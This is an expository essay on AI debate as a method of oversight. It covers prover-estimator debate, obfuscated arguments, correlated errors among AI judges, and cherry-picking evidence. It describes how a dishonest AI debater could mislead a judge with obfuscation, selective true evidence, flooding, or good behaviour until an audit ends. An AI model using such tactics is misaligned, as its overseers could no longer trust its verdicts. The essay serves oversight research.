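A judge may also need to break down the question of whether a paper is sound. Suppose the argument has three levels, each claim rests on 99 subclaims, and Alice says two-thirds of the subclaims are true each time. The full argument ends in 99³ = 970,299 questions for the judge. The sensitivity is at most 4 at each level, so one run of the debate catches a false claim with probability at least (1/4)³ = 1/64. The judge answers one question per run, and 293 runs are enough to catch a false claim with probability at least 99%.

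The advantage of sampling disappears quickly as the evidence becomes more evenly split. If Alice puts the share at 51% in a large literature, three levels require about 611,000 runs. Even at two-thirds, each added level quadruples the work, so the evidence has to be lopsided at every level and the argument can't have too many levels.

Li and colleagues also proved that no other method can do much better with the same argument. They imagine a checker that sees Alice's whole argument and combines an honest Bob with the judge. It can choose its questions in any order, but the only way to learn how a person would judge a final subclaim is to ask. If the sensitivity is at least ρ at every level, there are many different sets of final answers whose reversal would change the verdict. A checker that asks *m* questions can't look closely at all of them. For at least one such set, the chance that it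 asks about any member is no more than *m*/ρ^d, so it will usually reach the same conclusion whether or not those answers have been reversed. To be right with probability 1 − ε in both cases, it needs

m ≥ (1 − 2ε) × ρ^d

With ρ^d = 64 and 99% reliability, that is at least 63 questions. The random protocol uses 293, less than five times the minimum.

This doesn't contradict the earlier result that a judge can settle a dispute by reading 17 bits. That count left out Bob's work, whereas the new bound includes every judgment that Bob has to obtain. If Bob could work out for himself how people would judge all 970,299 final questions, he could point to an error and the judge would need to answer only one. But he would have to do far more work, which is impractical for many questions.

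The bound also depends on treating human judgment as a black box. Computer scientists have much more powerful ways to check a computation when they can use its internal structure. Li and colleagues think this is implausible for human judgment, because it would be like reading the program a person's mind runs. They leave open whether some weaker assumption about judges would help.

Like the 17-bit method, the protocol assumes a judge who never errs. If the judge gives the wrong answer at random 1% of the time, an honest Alice has only about a 5% chance of getting through 293 runs without a loss. Counting her losses would be fairer. An honest Alice would lose about 1% of runs, and a dishonest one at least 2.5%. Telling them apart with 99% reliability would take roughly 1,500 runs. That is still far fewer than 970,299 questions, but it is a lot for a judge with little time.

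Training requires less certainty from each debate than a single important verdict does. If a lie loses once in 64 debates and the truth never loses, training over many thousands of debates gives a model an incentive to stop lying. With 99 subclaims at each of three levels and no limit on sensitivity, a lie might lose only once in 970,299 debates, too rarely for the model to learn from it.

### Barnes's objections

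Beth Barnes, who had worked on the 2020 physics debates, admired the theory behind prover-estimator debate but did not think it should change many minds about obfuscated arguments. In the comments below Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes objected that the definition of stability excluded any argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step to be correct. That was true of the original definition, which required errors to shrink at each level. The corrected definition lets errors grow by a factor of ρ but requires more debates. Barnes's objection still matters in practice because a chain of 20 steps at each of three levels needs on the order of 20³ = 8,000 debates before a single error is likely to come up, as many as there are final steps to read.

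Barnes also said that the protocol did not solve the examples that had first raised the problem. The honest physics arguments were long and fragile, so a protocol that requires stability would reject them along with the dishonest ones. Jacob Pfau, who works on debate with Irving, asked whether Barnes had already known that obfuscation threatens only completeness, the ability of a true claim to win. If so, he said, he could see why the new protocol seemed less of an advance. Barnes replied that this had always been the concern. Ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated keeps a judge from being fooled, but it also makes many true claims lose.

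The disagreement is partly about what people hoped debate would do. For someone who mainly wants to stop AI systems from winning with lies, the 2025 result was an improvement, and the 2026 protocol is a larger one. Barnes wanted a way to learn whatever the debaters know. That would be easier if a protocol could distinguish arguments in which the debaters could quickly find any flaw from arguments in which they couldn't. Mathematicians can often see at once that a proposed lemma is wrong, so their failure to object to a long proof is some evidence that it is correct. Neither protocol gives the honest debater credit for this kind of evidence.

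Some knowledge may have no compact, stable argument. Barnes gave the example of unsupervised translation, in which a model learns to translate without having seen translated texts. The model may be right about what a sentence means because of faint patterns across a huge amount of text, and it may have no short list of reasons to give a judge. Those patterns could well be a lopsided accumulation of weak evidence, but sampling works only if Alice can state them as subclaims that people can eventually judge.

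Irving broadly agreed with Barnes. He said that an argument must be stable and compact, and that Alice must also know how to answer each of its subclaims. Without that last condition, he pointed out, one could use algebra to re-encode almost any problem so that it seemed to have plenty of independent evidence, even though Alice couldn't answer the new questions. The designers proved in 2025 that enough independent evidence for the judge's final questions yields a stable argument, but they did not show how often such evidence exists.

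Pfau suggested testing this on a question of taste. Two debaters can see a textbook's proof of a theorem but the judge can't, and the debaters argue about whether the proof uses some other theorem. A dishonest debater can present a different proof that is also correct, so the honest one has to explain why the textbook's author would have preferred the standard proof. Pfau wasn't sure what would count as independent evidence in such a case.

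Irving wanted more debates with human participants, because he thought later experiments had been too weak to detect obfuscated arguments. Barnes asked for well-informed judges and a demanding standard that requires a protocol to give the right answer very reliably, not just beat a baseline. Barnes also acknowledged that the honest debaters of 2020 might have used the wrong tactics. They could perhaps have supported the same answer with several independent lines of evidence instead of defending one long chain of argument about icebergs or trains.

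## How can the judge know that the lines of evidence are independent?

An honest debater with several independent lines of evidence doesn't have to rely on one long chain of argument. But a judge can rarely tell whether the lines are independent by examining them one at a time. Fifteen findings can each be right 90% of the time and still all be wrong in the same cases. If they are, a judge who assumes independence may underestimate the risk of error by a factor of thousands.

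### A couple in a yellow car

In June 1964 someone pushed Juanita Brooks to the ground in a Los Angeles alley and took her purse. Witnesses described a white woman with a blonde ponytail, who left in a yellow car driven by a Black man with a beard and moustache. The police arrested Malcolm and Janet Collins, who fitted the description. At the trial, a mathematics instructor explained that the probability of several independent events all occurring is the product of their separate probabilities. The prosecutor supplied a probability for each of six characteristics, such as 1 in 10 for a partly yellow car, and multiplied them to get 1 in 12 million. The jury convicted the couple.

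In *People v. Collins* (1968), the Supreme Court of California overturned Malcolm Collins's conviction. The prosecutor had multiplied the probabilities of six characteristics to get a 1 in 12 million chance that a random couple would fit the description. The court found no evidence for any of the six figures and no proof that the characteristics were independent. The prosecutor had multiplied 1 in 10 for a beard by 1 in 4 for a moustache, although most men with beards probably have moustaches too. If all of them do, the moustache adds nothing and the result becomes 1 in 3 million. The prosecutor had also treated the 1 in 12 million as the probability that the couple were innocent. The court calculated that if the area had about 12 million couples and at least one fitted the description, the chance that another did too was about 41%.

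There is a correct way to multiply likelihood ratios when findings overlap:

LR(A and B) = LR(A) × LR(B, given A)

The last term is the likelihood ratio of B once we know A. If A is a man's beard and B is his moustache, this ratio is close to 1. The rule always works, but it is hard for a judge to apply because the ratio for the twentieth finding depends on the nineteen before it, and no published paper reports such a number.

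### What correlated findings are worth

A formula from survey statistics gives a rough answer when the overlap is the same throughout. Suppose *n* measurements have errors of the same typical size, and the errors of any two have a correlation of *r*, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always go wrong together. Averaging the measurements then reduces the error only as much as averaging a smaller number of independent ones would:

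effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

The statistician Leslie Kish published the formula in 1965. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applies it to panels of AI judges. As *n* grows, the effective number approaches 1/*r*. With a correlation of only 0.01, a hundred findings count as about 50 independent ones, a thousand count as about 91, and no number of findings counts as more than 100.

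If the errors follow a bell curve, the weights shrink in the same proportion. With a correlation of 0.1, the twenty weak findings from earlier count as only 6.9 independent ones and multiply the odds by about 16 instead of 3,325.

*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) points out that the formula describes what happens when we average errors. A majority vote over the same findings can be wrong more or less often than we would expect from the effective number.

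### Is varied evidence always better?

The usual advice is to collect evidence of different kinds, so that a fault in one method doesn't affect the rest. Philosophers call the underlying idea the variety-of-evidence thesis. It holds that, other things being equal, more varied evidence confirms a hypothesis more strongly. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann showed in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003) that the thesis has exceptions.

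Suppose an instrument has a 20% chance of being reliable, in which case it reads "positive" exactly when the hypothesis is true. Otherwise its readings are random, and 20% of them are positive. Two positive readings from separate instruments have a likelihood ratio of about 5.1. Two from the same instrument are stronger evidence, with a ratio of 7.25, because a random instrument gives two positives only 4% of the time, so the second reading is also evidence that the instrument works. In this model, repeating the test on one instrument is better whenever the chance that it is unreliable, multiplied by the chance that a random reading is negative, exceeds one half. Here the product is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.

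François Claveau objected in 2013 that unreliable sources are often biased rather than random. If a biased instrument has given one positive reading, it will give another, so the second adds no evidence. The ratio for two readings from one instrument drops to 2.25, while two separate instruments still give 5.1. The thesis then holds for sources that are either wholly shared or wholly separate, but Claveau found new exceptions for sources that are partly independent. In 2019 Claveau and Olivier Grenier concluded that the thesis is at best a rule of thumb. Barbara Osimani and Jürgen Landes then built a model in which reliable instruments sometimes err and biased ones are not completely biased. The thesis still failed in some cases, but it held in most of the realistic ones.

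Claveau's biased instrument is the more relevant one for a debate judge. A dishonest debater will look for sources that consistently favor their side, and repetition doesn't expose such sources.

Jonah Sinick, a mathematician by training, made an informal case in 2013 for relying on many weak arguments instead of one fairly strong one. Sinick's example was the claim that studying a quantitative subject raises a graduate's earnings. Six weak arguments support it, including that such graduates earn more, that employers take the degree as a sign of intelligence, and that conventional wisdom agrees. Suppose one good argument is enough to establish the claim, and each argument independently has an even chance of being worthless. The chance that all six are worthless is then 1 in 64, or 1.6%. Sinick was only about 90% confident in the claim, because the objections to the arguments overlapped.

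The main danger is a single bias behind all the arguments. An investor may like a start-up because its sector is growing, colleagues favour the sector, impressive people are joining it and the project itself looks good, but a bubble could explain all four. If there were even a 10% chance of a similar shared bias behind Sinick's six arguments, the chance that they all fail would rise from 1.6% to about 11%. Having sixty arguments instead of six would hardly reduce it.

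### Stable arguments from independent support

In prover-estimator debate, one debater assigns probabilities to the other's subclaims, and a true claim can win only if the argument for it is stable. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) sets out the protocol. Its first version, from June 2025, included a theorem (8.3) that the debaters can rebuild an argument in a stable form if each human judgment at the bottom of it has enough independent support.

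The proof adapts John von Neumann's method for making reliable circuits from unreliable parts:

1. Replace each judgment at the bottom with κ separate judgments that bear on the same point, and take the majority.
2. Make κ copies of every step that uses those results, each with fresh judgments of its own, and take the majority of the copies.
3. Do the same at each level up to the main claim.

An argument with *d* levels needs κ^d judgments for each original one. With 15 copies at each of three levels, that is 3,375.

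The theorem's independence condition requires each judgment to be very likely to be right regardless of the others, even if all the others are wrong. If this condition holds, the chance that the majority is wrong falls exponentially as κ grows.

The first version of the paper acknowledged that nobody can verify this independence by asking the judge more questions. The judge gives one answer to each question, and fifteen correct answers look the same whether they would have failed separately or together. The paper left the problem open and suggested that the debaters might also debate the structure of the evidence.

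### A blind spot that no single check reveals

A forum note from August 2026, *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, examines what happens when the lines of evidence are not independent. In its main example, they all have a hidden dependence on one flawed assumption. The assumption is usually harmless, but when it fails, every line of evidence fails too.

Suppose a judge follows the majority of 15 lines of evidence, each of which is wrong 10% of the time. If the errors are independent, the majority is wrong only about once in 30,000 debates, because at least eight lines have to be wrong at the same time. If all the errors come from one blind spot, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, and adding more lines with the same blind spot doesn't help. The judge can't tell these two cases apart by checking any single line, however often, because its error rate is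 10% in both.

Some patterns of error make the majority wrong more often than a single blind spot does. A blind spot makes all fifteen lines wrong together, but eight wrong lines are enough to make the majority wrong. On average 1.5 of the 15 lines are wrong, and the majority is wrong only when at least eight lines are, so it can be wrong at most 1.5/8 = 18.75% of the time. It reaches that rate if exactly eight lines, chosen at random, fail whenever any do.

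| How the 15 lines fail | Correlation between two lines | Effective number | Majority wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0 | 15 | 0.003% |
| In five separate groups of three | 0.14 on average | 5 | 0.86% |
| Exactly eight at a time | 0.44 | 2.1 | 18.75% |
| All together | 1 | 1 | 10% |

Lines that fail eight at a time mislead the judge nearly twice as often as lines that all fail together, even though their effective number is twice as high.

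The note also gives a ceiling on the risk for a judge who knows only two things, the error rate of each line, ε, and the correlation between any two, *r*. The derivation is short. Imagine that each debate has its own hidden error rate, which is ε on average, and that within a debate the lines go wrong independently at that rate. The errors are then correlated only because the hidden rate varies from debate to debate, and its variance must be *r*ε(1 − ε). With very many lines, the majority is wrong when the hidden rate is above one half. Cantelli's inequality limits how often a quantity with a known variance can be that far above its average:

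chance of a wrong majority ≤ rε(1 − ε) / (rε(1 − ε) + (1/2 − ε)²)

With an error rate of 10% and a correlation of 0.01, the ceiling on the risk is 0.56%, however many lines there are. That is more than 150 times the risk from fifteen independent lines.

The note wrongly describes its blind spot as the extreme case of this formula. The risk can reach the formula's ceiling only when the correlation *r* is at most (1/2 − ε)/(1 − ε), or 0.44 in this example. For the risk to reach the ceiling, the hidden rate must switch between just over one half and some lower value. When *r* is 0.44, that lower value is zero and the ceiling is 20%. For higher correlations the formula keeps rising, to 36% when *r* is 1, but the true maximum falls back to 10%, which is the risk from the single blind spot. The note's main warning still holds, since correlations far too small to show up in any check of single lines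 can cancel most of the benefit of having many.

A judge who relies on the definition of stability that Brown-Cohen and colleagues adopted in July 2026 doesn't need to know whether the lines are independent. The definition's limit on the chance of a wrong verdict, ρ × ε, holds however the errors are correlated, even in the worst arrangement. When all fifteen lines support the claim, the sensitivity ρ is 15/8, so if ε is 10%, the limit is 18.75%.

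This guarantee gives up the exponential gain. With 101 lines in agreement, ρ is 1.98 and the guaranteed ceiling is 19.8%, compared with 10% for a single line. Adding lines of evidence can therefore never improve the guarantee, so the debaters have to make each line more reliable instead. This is a large concession, since consilience is supposed to make a strong case out of weak findings.

### AI models that make the same mistakes

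In a debate between AI systems, the debaters may also find, read and grade the evidence. If one model misreads fifteen papers in the same way, its fifteen readings share an error and are not independent. The natural precaution is to use models from different companies.

Consulting different language models helps less than one might hope, because they often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often. The more accurate two models were, the more their remaining errors coincided, even if their makers and designs were different.

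Kohli asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine votes were worth 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, while independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on less than one. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time. People often disagree about such sentences, so some of these errors are debatable, but Kohli found similar results on a task that involved comparing pairs of chatbot answers.

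Other studies from 2026 had similar results. The ten open models in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) were together worth 3.5 independent judges, and differences in model family, prompt style or training seed did not explain their shared errors. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling, errors had a correlation of 0.53 between models of the same family and 0.34 between models of different families. Its 21 judges were together worth about 2.6 independent votes, though the panel still did better than any single member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority of fifteen models was right 84.3% of the time and the best single model 90.5%. For nearly every question, at least one model had the right answer, but the majority often outvoted it.

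AI models' forecasts may be even less independent. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. By Kish's formula, the three models together provide about as much evidence as 1.2 independent models.

Claude and Gemini were an exception on the 62 tasks in *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026). Their errors had a correlation of only 0.12, while those of eight other models averaged 0.90. But the same two models had a correlation of 0.74 in the forecasting study. Two models that are nearly independent on one kind of question may not be on another, so a judge would need correlations measured on the kind of question at issue.

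The likely causes are hard to remove. *Three Ceilings* (2026) reviews research that points to shared training text, training one model on another's output, and similar alignment methods.

Agreement that models reach by talking to each other deserves even less credit. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), teams of small models made rough numerical estimates and then debated them. Debate reduced the disagreement within a team by 61% to 93%, but the resulting estimates were only 2% to 8% better than a single model's. A judge who saw the final estimates could easily mistake their closeness for the kind of agreement that persuaded Perrin's readers.

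### Auditing, tracing and debating independence

The August note suggests auditing past debates as one remedy. If people later learned which lines of evidence had been wrong, they could estimate the correlation between the errors and put it into the formula. If each line is wrong 10% of the time, the correlation must be below about 0.2 to guarantee that many lines together mislead less often than one. At the 0.39 that Kohli measured, many lines together could mislead up to 18% of the time.

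An audit can easily miss rare joint failures. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), fifteen leading models were all wrong on 16 of 480 questions, or 3.3%. A standard statistical model that used only the average correlation between pairs predicted 0.11%, one-thirtieth of the actual rate. Counting joint failures directly avoids this error but requires many debates. Three hundred debates without a joint failure would rule out, with 95% confidence, only joint failure rates above 1 in 100. To confirm the rate of 1 in 30,000 expected under independence, auditors would need about 90,000 such debates. According to the note, a patient debater could also behave well until the audit ended.

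Tracing where the findings came from is often better. Debate suits this when the overlap is on record, because the opponent has an incentive to find it and the judge can check it quickly. For example, the judge can confirm in a minute that eight papers use the same patient database. Proving that there is no overlap is much harder. Fifteen lines of evidence form 105 pairs, and the claim that no pair shares a source fails if a single pair does, so it is as fragile as any long chain of reasoning.

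The judge doesn't need full independence, because a majority of fifteen lines can still be reliable when some of them share a source. If five separate sources each lie behind three lines, the majority is wrong 0.86% of the time, far more often than with full independence but much less often than a single line. The judge most needs to rule out one source behind eight or more lines, since that source could overturn the majority by itself. The judge can look for one using the sampling method of the previous section, applied to the origins of the evidence rather than its quality. Two lines drawn at random will both depend on such a source at least 27% of the time, so fifteen random pairs would include at least one such pair with about 99% probability.

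Tracing two lines of evidence back to their origins works only if it reveals their common source. Published papers name their datasets but often not their suppliers, and no one can trace an AI model's reading of a paper back to the training text that shaped it. If neither debater can find the common source, the judge faces something very like an obfuscated argument.

The debaters could also argue about independence directly, as the first version of the prover-estimator paper suggested. According to the August note, this leads to an obvious regress. Suppose Alice says that two laboratories worked separately, and cites their purchase records, their staff lists and a statement from each director. Bob can ask whether those pieces of evidence are independent, and then ask the same about whatever Alice offers in reply.

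The regress ends when a single piece of evidence is strong enough to settle a point on its own, or when people outside the debate have already settled it. For example, in *People v. Soto* (1999), the Supreme Court of California let prosecutors multiply the frequencies of separate DNA markers because population geneticists generally accepted the calculation. The judges did not have to establish for themselves that the markers were independent. In 1968 the same court had doubted that anyone could ever collect the equivalent figures for beards, ponytails and yellow cars.

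## What stops a debater from choosing only the evidence that helps?

A debater can mislead a judge by picking lines of evidence that all point the same way, even if those lines are fully independent. A ban on lying doesn't prevent this. An opponent who knows the whole literature can correct most of the distortion, but only if the judge has time to consider the missing evidence or both sides have agreed which studies count.

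A debater cherry-picks by showing the judge a selection of true evidence that misrepresents the whole, and debate experiments often encourage this. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), two language models accuse different suspects in the same story. They are not allowed to invent facts, but they are instructed to present preselected facts that favour their own side. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), the debaters are instructed to prioritise sources that strongly support their stance and to expect a judge who may have limited access to evidence.

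### Misleading with true evidence

The simplest method is omission. A debater who knows of 40 studies for a claim and 60 against it mentions only the 40.

A debater can also split one finding into several. Five papers from a single clinical trial look like five results, and a judge who counts papers will count the trial five times.

Flooding works by using up the judge's time. If one document out of 20 is decisive and the judge reads ten at random, the judge has a 50% chance of seeing it. If a debater adds 180 harmless documents, the chance falls to 5%.

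A debater can also mislead by attacking only the weakest items. Suppose three of the twenty weak findings from earlier are faulty, and an opponent exposes those three. The opponent has told the truth, and the other seventeen still raise even odds to about 985 to 1. But the judge has seen all three examined findings fail, and may assume that most of the rest would fail too. If the opponent had picked three findings at random, the chance that all three would be faulty is only 1 in 1,140.

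Finally, a debater can argue about which studies count. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) mentions a class of heart drugs that looked highly successful in studies of irregular heartbeats. Later studies that measured deaths showed that the drugs substantially increased them. The industry had funded the first kind of study. A debater could win by persuading the judge that heartbeats are the right measure, because the studies of deaths would then not count.

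### Forty studies against sixty

Suppose there are 100 equally good studies, 40 for a claim and 60 against, and the correct verdict follows the majority. The judge has time to read twenty. If each debater shows ten studies that support its side, the judge sees a tie. The judge would also see a tie if the split were 10 to 90, so the judge learns almost nothing about the other eighty studies from reading these twenty.

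A judge who ignores the debaters and draws studies at random does better with less reading:

| Studies drawn | Chance that most of them support the claim |
|---|---|
| 11 | 23% |
| 21 | 15% |
| 31 | 9% |
| 51 | 2% |

Eleven randomly chosen studies mislead the judge about a quarter of the time, which is poor but much better than a tie. If the split were 20 to 80, they would mislead the judge less than 1% of the time.

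### Reading silence as bad news

Economists have studied a more hopeful possibility, that a judge can infer what evidence shows from a debater's choice to withhold it. In *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981), a salesman has data about a product and wants the buyer to buy as much as possible. He may withhold data but can't falsify it.

Suppose the product has a quality grade from 1 to 5, all equally likely, and the salesman can prove the grade. If the buyer took silence to mean an average product, grade 3, any salesman with a 4 or 5 would show the proof. Silence would then mean a grade of 1, 2 or 3, which average 2, so a salesman with a 3 would show it too. That leaves grades 1 and 2, which average 1.5, so a salesman with a 2 would also show it. Only a salesman with a 1 would stay silent, and the buyer could infer the grade from his silence. Economists call this unravelling. It leads the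 salesman to disclose everything that matters, even without a competitor.

The argument holds only if the salesman's reports are true, disclosure costs nothing, and the buyer can tell when the salesman is withholding something and then assumes the worst. A debate judge often can't tell when a debater is withholding evidence. If a debater doesn't mention a trial, the judge may not know that the trial exists, or whether the debater has heard of it.

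People also tend to be too trusting. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), participants played a simple version of this game. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld the rest, and many receivers were not sceptical enough when a sender stayed silent, unless they had repeated feedback. In *Endogenous sample selection and partial naiveté* (Esponda and Vespa, 2015), participants could easily have corrected for the biased selection of data if they understood it was biased, but essentially none did so optimally.

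Language models may have a similar weakness. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) describes models that check claims against evidence. They can answer that the evidence supports the claim, refutes it, is insufficient, or is conflicting or cherry-picked. They use the last two, noncommittal verdicts less often than they should, even though their instructions explain what cherry-picking is.

Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only some of the data, which is closer to the position of a judge with little time. In one equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing strategy, the salesman shows the most favourable items he has room for, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst item shown. If a debater shows the ten best of 100 findings and the tenth is feeble, the judge can conclude that the other ninety are feeble or worse. But if each study is simply for or against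 the claim, and all ten shown are for it, the judge learns nothing about the other ninety from this rule.

A fixed order for the evidence solves this problem. *Debates and Decisions* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2001) describes an earlier model by the economists Fishman and Hagerty, in which a speaker can show only one of several equally informative signals. Under the best rule, the signals are ranked, and if the speaker shows a later one, the listener concludes that all the earlier ones were unfavourable.

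The same idea would break the tie between the debaters. The 100 studies are numbered in a random order, and each debater shows the first ten that favour its side. The judge rules for the side whose tenth study has the lower number, so a debater who skips a favourable study only makes its own case look worse. The tenth supporting study will typically be at about number 25, and the tenth opposing one at about number 17. This method gives the wrong verdict 16% of the time, exactly as often as a random draw of 19 studies. The debaters still choose everything the judge sees, but the judge can now tell from the numbering how many studies they passed over.

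### Opponents with opposite interests

A debate judge also has an advantage over Milgrom's buyer, because a second party wants to reveal what the first one hides. Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, asked when such competition brings out all the relevant information. Competition may be unnecessary if the decision maker is sophisticated and well informed, and is generally not enough otherwise. But according to Botelho's (2001) summary of the result in *Strategic behavior at trial*, when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, even a decision maker who ignores their motives can reach the decision that full information would support.

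As Gentzkow and Kamenica state the condition, at least one party must want the truth known, whatever it is. Debate meets this condition because it is zero-sum. If the judge is about to rule for the wrong side because of a missing fact, the other debater has an incentive to supply it. However, that debater must know the fact and be able to prove it, and the judge must have time for it. When the debaters tie at ten studies each, only the last requirement is unmet. Both debaters know all 100 studies and have opposite interests, but the judge doesn't have time to learn which side has more.

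A trusting judge can sometimes get the right answer when evidence is costly. In *Naive, Biased, Yet Bayesian* (Froeb and Kobayashi, 1996), a jury treats the evidence it sees as a random sample, even though the parties selected it. The jury still reaches the decision that full information would support, provided both sides produce evidence. Botelho explains the model with coin flips. Each flip costs the same, the plaintiff shows the jury only heads, and the defendant shows only tails. If the coin lands heads 60% of the time, the plaintiff needs an average of 1.67 flips to get each head, and the defendant needs 2.5 to get each tail. When both sides spend the same amount, the jury sees heads and tails in a ratio of 60 to 40, which matches the coin's true odds.

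A limit of ten studies per side removes this protection, because the debater with the stronger case can no longer show more studies than its opponent. The protection also weakens if AI debaters can search the literature with almost no effort. Limiting how many studies each debater may look through would make more sense than limiting how many it may show, but it is harder to enforce.

Other models of trials are less encouraging. Botelho reports that Farmer and Pecorino (2000) modelled the jury's bias differently and found that competition could make it worse. In *Adversarial Decision Making* (Froeb, Ganglmair and Tschantz, 2016), each side presents the court with its own interpretation of the same evidence, and the decisions favour the side with the less likely, more extreme interpretation. This bias disappears as the evidence grows or the court gets better at judging how well each interpretation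 fits, but a judge with little time is limited in both respects.

### Five aspects and two arguments

Glazer and Rubinstein worked out the best rules for a debate that is too short for all the evidence. A listener has to choose between two outcomes. Five independent aspects matter equally, and each favours one side or the other, so the right outcome is the one that at least three aspects favour. Both debaters know all five aspects, but the listener knows none of them and can hear only two arguments. Debaters argue by showing that a particular aspect favours their own side, and they can't lie.

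There are 2⁵ = 32 possible combinations. Glazer and Rubinstein counted how many lead to the wrong verdict under each set of rules:

| Rules | Wrong verdicts out of 32 |
|---|---|
| One debater speaks and wins by showing any two aspects | 10 |
| One debater speaks and must show two neighbouring aspects, such as 2 and 3 | 5 |
| One debater speaks and must show two aspects from 1, 2 and 3, or else 4 and 5 | 4 |
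| Both debaters show one aspect at the same time, under the best rule | 5 |
| One debater shows an aspect and the other replies, under the best rule | 3 |

When a debater can win with any two favourable aspects, the verdict is wrong in all ten combinations where exactly two favour that debater. Accepting only certain pairs reduces these errors, because a debater with only two favourable aspects often lacks an acceptable pair. The best rule for a single speaker never rejects a speaker who deserves to win, since three favourable aspects always include two from the same group. When both debaters speak at the same time, the figure of 5 is an average, because their best strategies can involve random choices.

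The best procedure lets Alice show one aspect and Bob reply, but only certain replies count:

| Alice shows aspect | Bob wins only if he shows aspect |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 or 5 |
| 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 or 5 |
| 5 | 1 or 4 |

Suppose aspects 1, 2 and 4 favour Alice, and she shows aspect 1. Bob would need aspect 2 to answer it, but aspect 2 favours her. He can truthfully show aspect 3, which matters just as much, but he still loses, as he should.

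If every reply counted, Bob would win unless all five aspects favoured Alice, which would be wrong in 15 combinations. If no reply counted, Alice could win with a single favourable aspect, which would also be wrong in 15. Because only some replies count, showing one aspect in effect makes a claim about others too. When Alice shows aspect 2, she in effect claims that 2, 3 and 5 all favour her, and Bob can refute this with 3 or 5. When she shows aspect 1, she in effect claims that 1 and 2 do. The rule picks the wrong winner in only three combinations. Alice wins undeservedly when exactly aspects 1 and 2, or exactly 3 and 4, favour her, and she loses undeservedly when exactly 1, 3 and 5 do.

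The listener therefore learns about aspects that nobody mentions. When Bob answers aspect 1 with aspect 3, he reveals that aspect 2 didn't support him. A listener who read three or four aspects at random and followed the majority, tossing a coin for ties, would be wrong in six combinations on average. A listener who heard two arguments under the best rule would be wrong in three.

This conflicts with the natural idea that equally strong arguments should be equally good replies. Under the optimal rule, neither aspect 1 nor aspect 3 is a good reply to the other. Glazer and Rubinstein proved that every optimal rule contains at least one such pair.

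They suspected that people already interpret replies in this way. They asked students in Tel Aviv which capital they would cite as an example of improving education if an opponent had shown that education had got worse in Bangkok and they had time for only one example. Half of the 38 students chose Manila over Mexico City, Cairo and Brussels. When the opponent's city was Amsterdam, 78% of another 62 students chose Brussels. In a debate about television channels, 69% of 58 students thought a report about Wednesday was a better reply to one about Tuesday than a report about Thursday was. These were small, informal surveys, and some students may have thought that neighbouring cities have similar schools. The television question was meant to rule out that kind of explanation.

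People are unlikely to use the optimal rule, because it is hard to state in ordinary language. A simpler rule would require a debater to answer a Far Eastern city with another Far Eastern city, and any other city with one outside the Far East. This rule leads to seven wrong verdicts, so familiar standards of relevance don't always make good debate rules.

All these mistakes come from allowing only arguments that prove one aspect at a time. Glazer and Rubinstein also describe a debate that produces no mistakes. Alice lists three of the five aspects that she says favour her, and Bob wins only if he shows that one of them doesn't. The listener needs proof of at most one aspect. With 100 studies, a debater would list 51 and its opponent would point to a false entry. Debaters in AI debate can similarly point to an error. The method works because everyone knows the exact number of aspects or studies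 in advance.

### Tobacco companies and real studies

No such list existed in the dispute over smoking and lung cancer. Weatherall and colleagues summarise the history from *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), by Erik Conway and Naomi Oreskes, the historian quoted earlier on continental drift. In December 1952 *Reader's Digest*, then the world's most widely circulated publication, published "Cancer by the Carton". The next year doctors in New York reported that mice painted with cigarette tar developed malignant tumours. The heads of six large American tobacco companies hired the public relations firm Hill and Knowlton, and in December 1953 they agreed to counter the research with more research.

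In 1954 tobacco companies hired a prominent geneticist, C. C. Little, to run the new Tobacco Industry Research Committee. That year the committee sent a pamphlet to nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policy makers. In it, the committee emphasised independent research that suited the industry and questioned the rest. The industry also funded its own research and published only the favourable results.

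Some of the research the committee funded was excellent. Wilhelm Hueper of the National Cancer Institute, for example, showed convincingly that asbestos causes lung cancer. This important finding was hardly evidence that cigarettes don't cause it too, but the industry could use it to suggest that something other than smoking was to blame.

Weatherall and colleagues built a computer model to see whether someone could mislead people by sharing only real studies. In the model, scientists compare an old treatment that works half the time with a new one that is slightly better, though at first they don't know whether it is better or worse. They test it in rounds, share results with their neighbours and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. Policy makers, who do no research, start out doubtful about the new treatment and hear from some of the scientists. A propagandist sees every result and shows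 the policy makers only those that make the new treatment look worse.

Nobody in the model lies or does bad science. But under many settings, the scientists correctly became more than 99% confident that the new treatment was better, while the policy makers became nearly certain that the old one was. Without the propagandist, the policy makers' beliefs lagged only slightly behind the scientists'.

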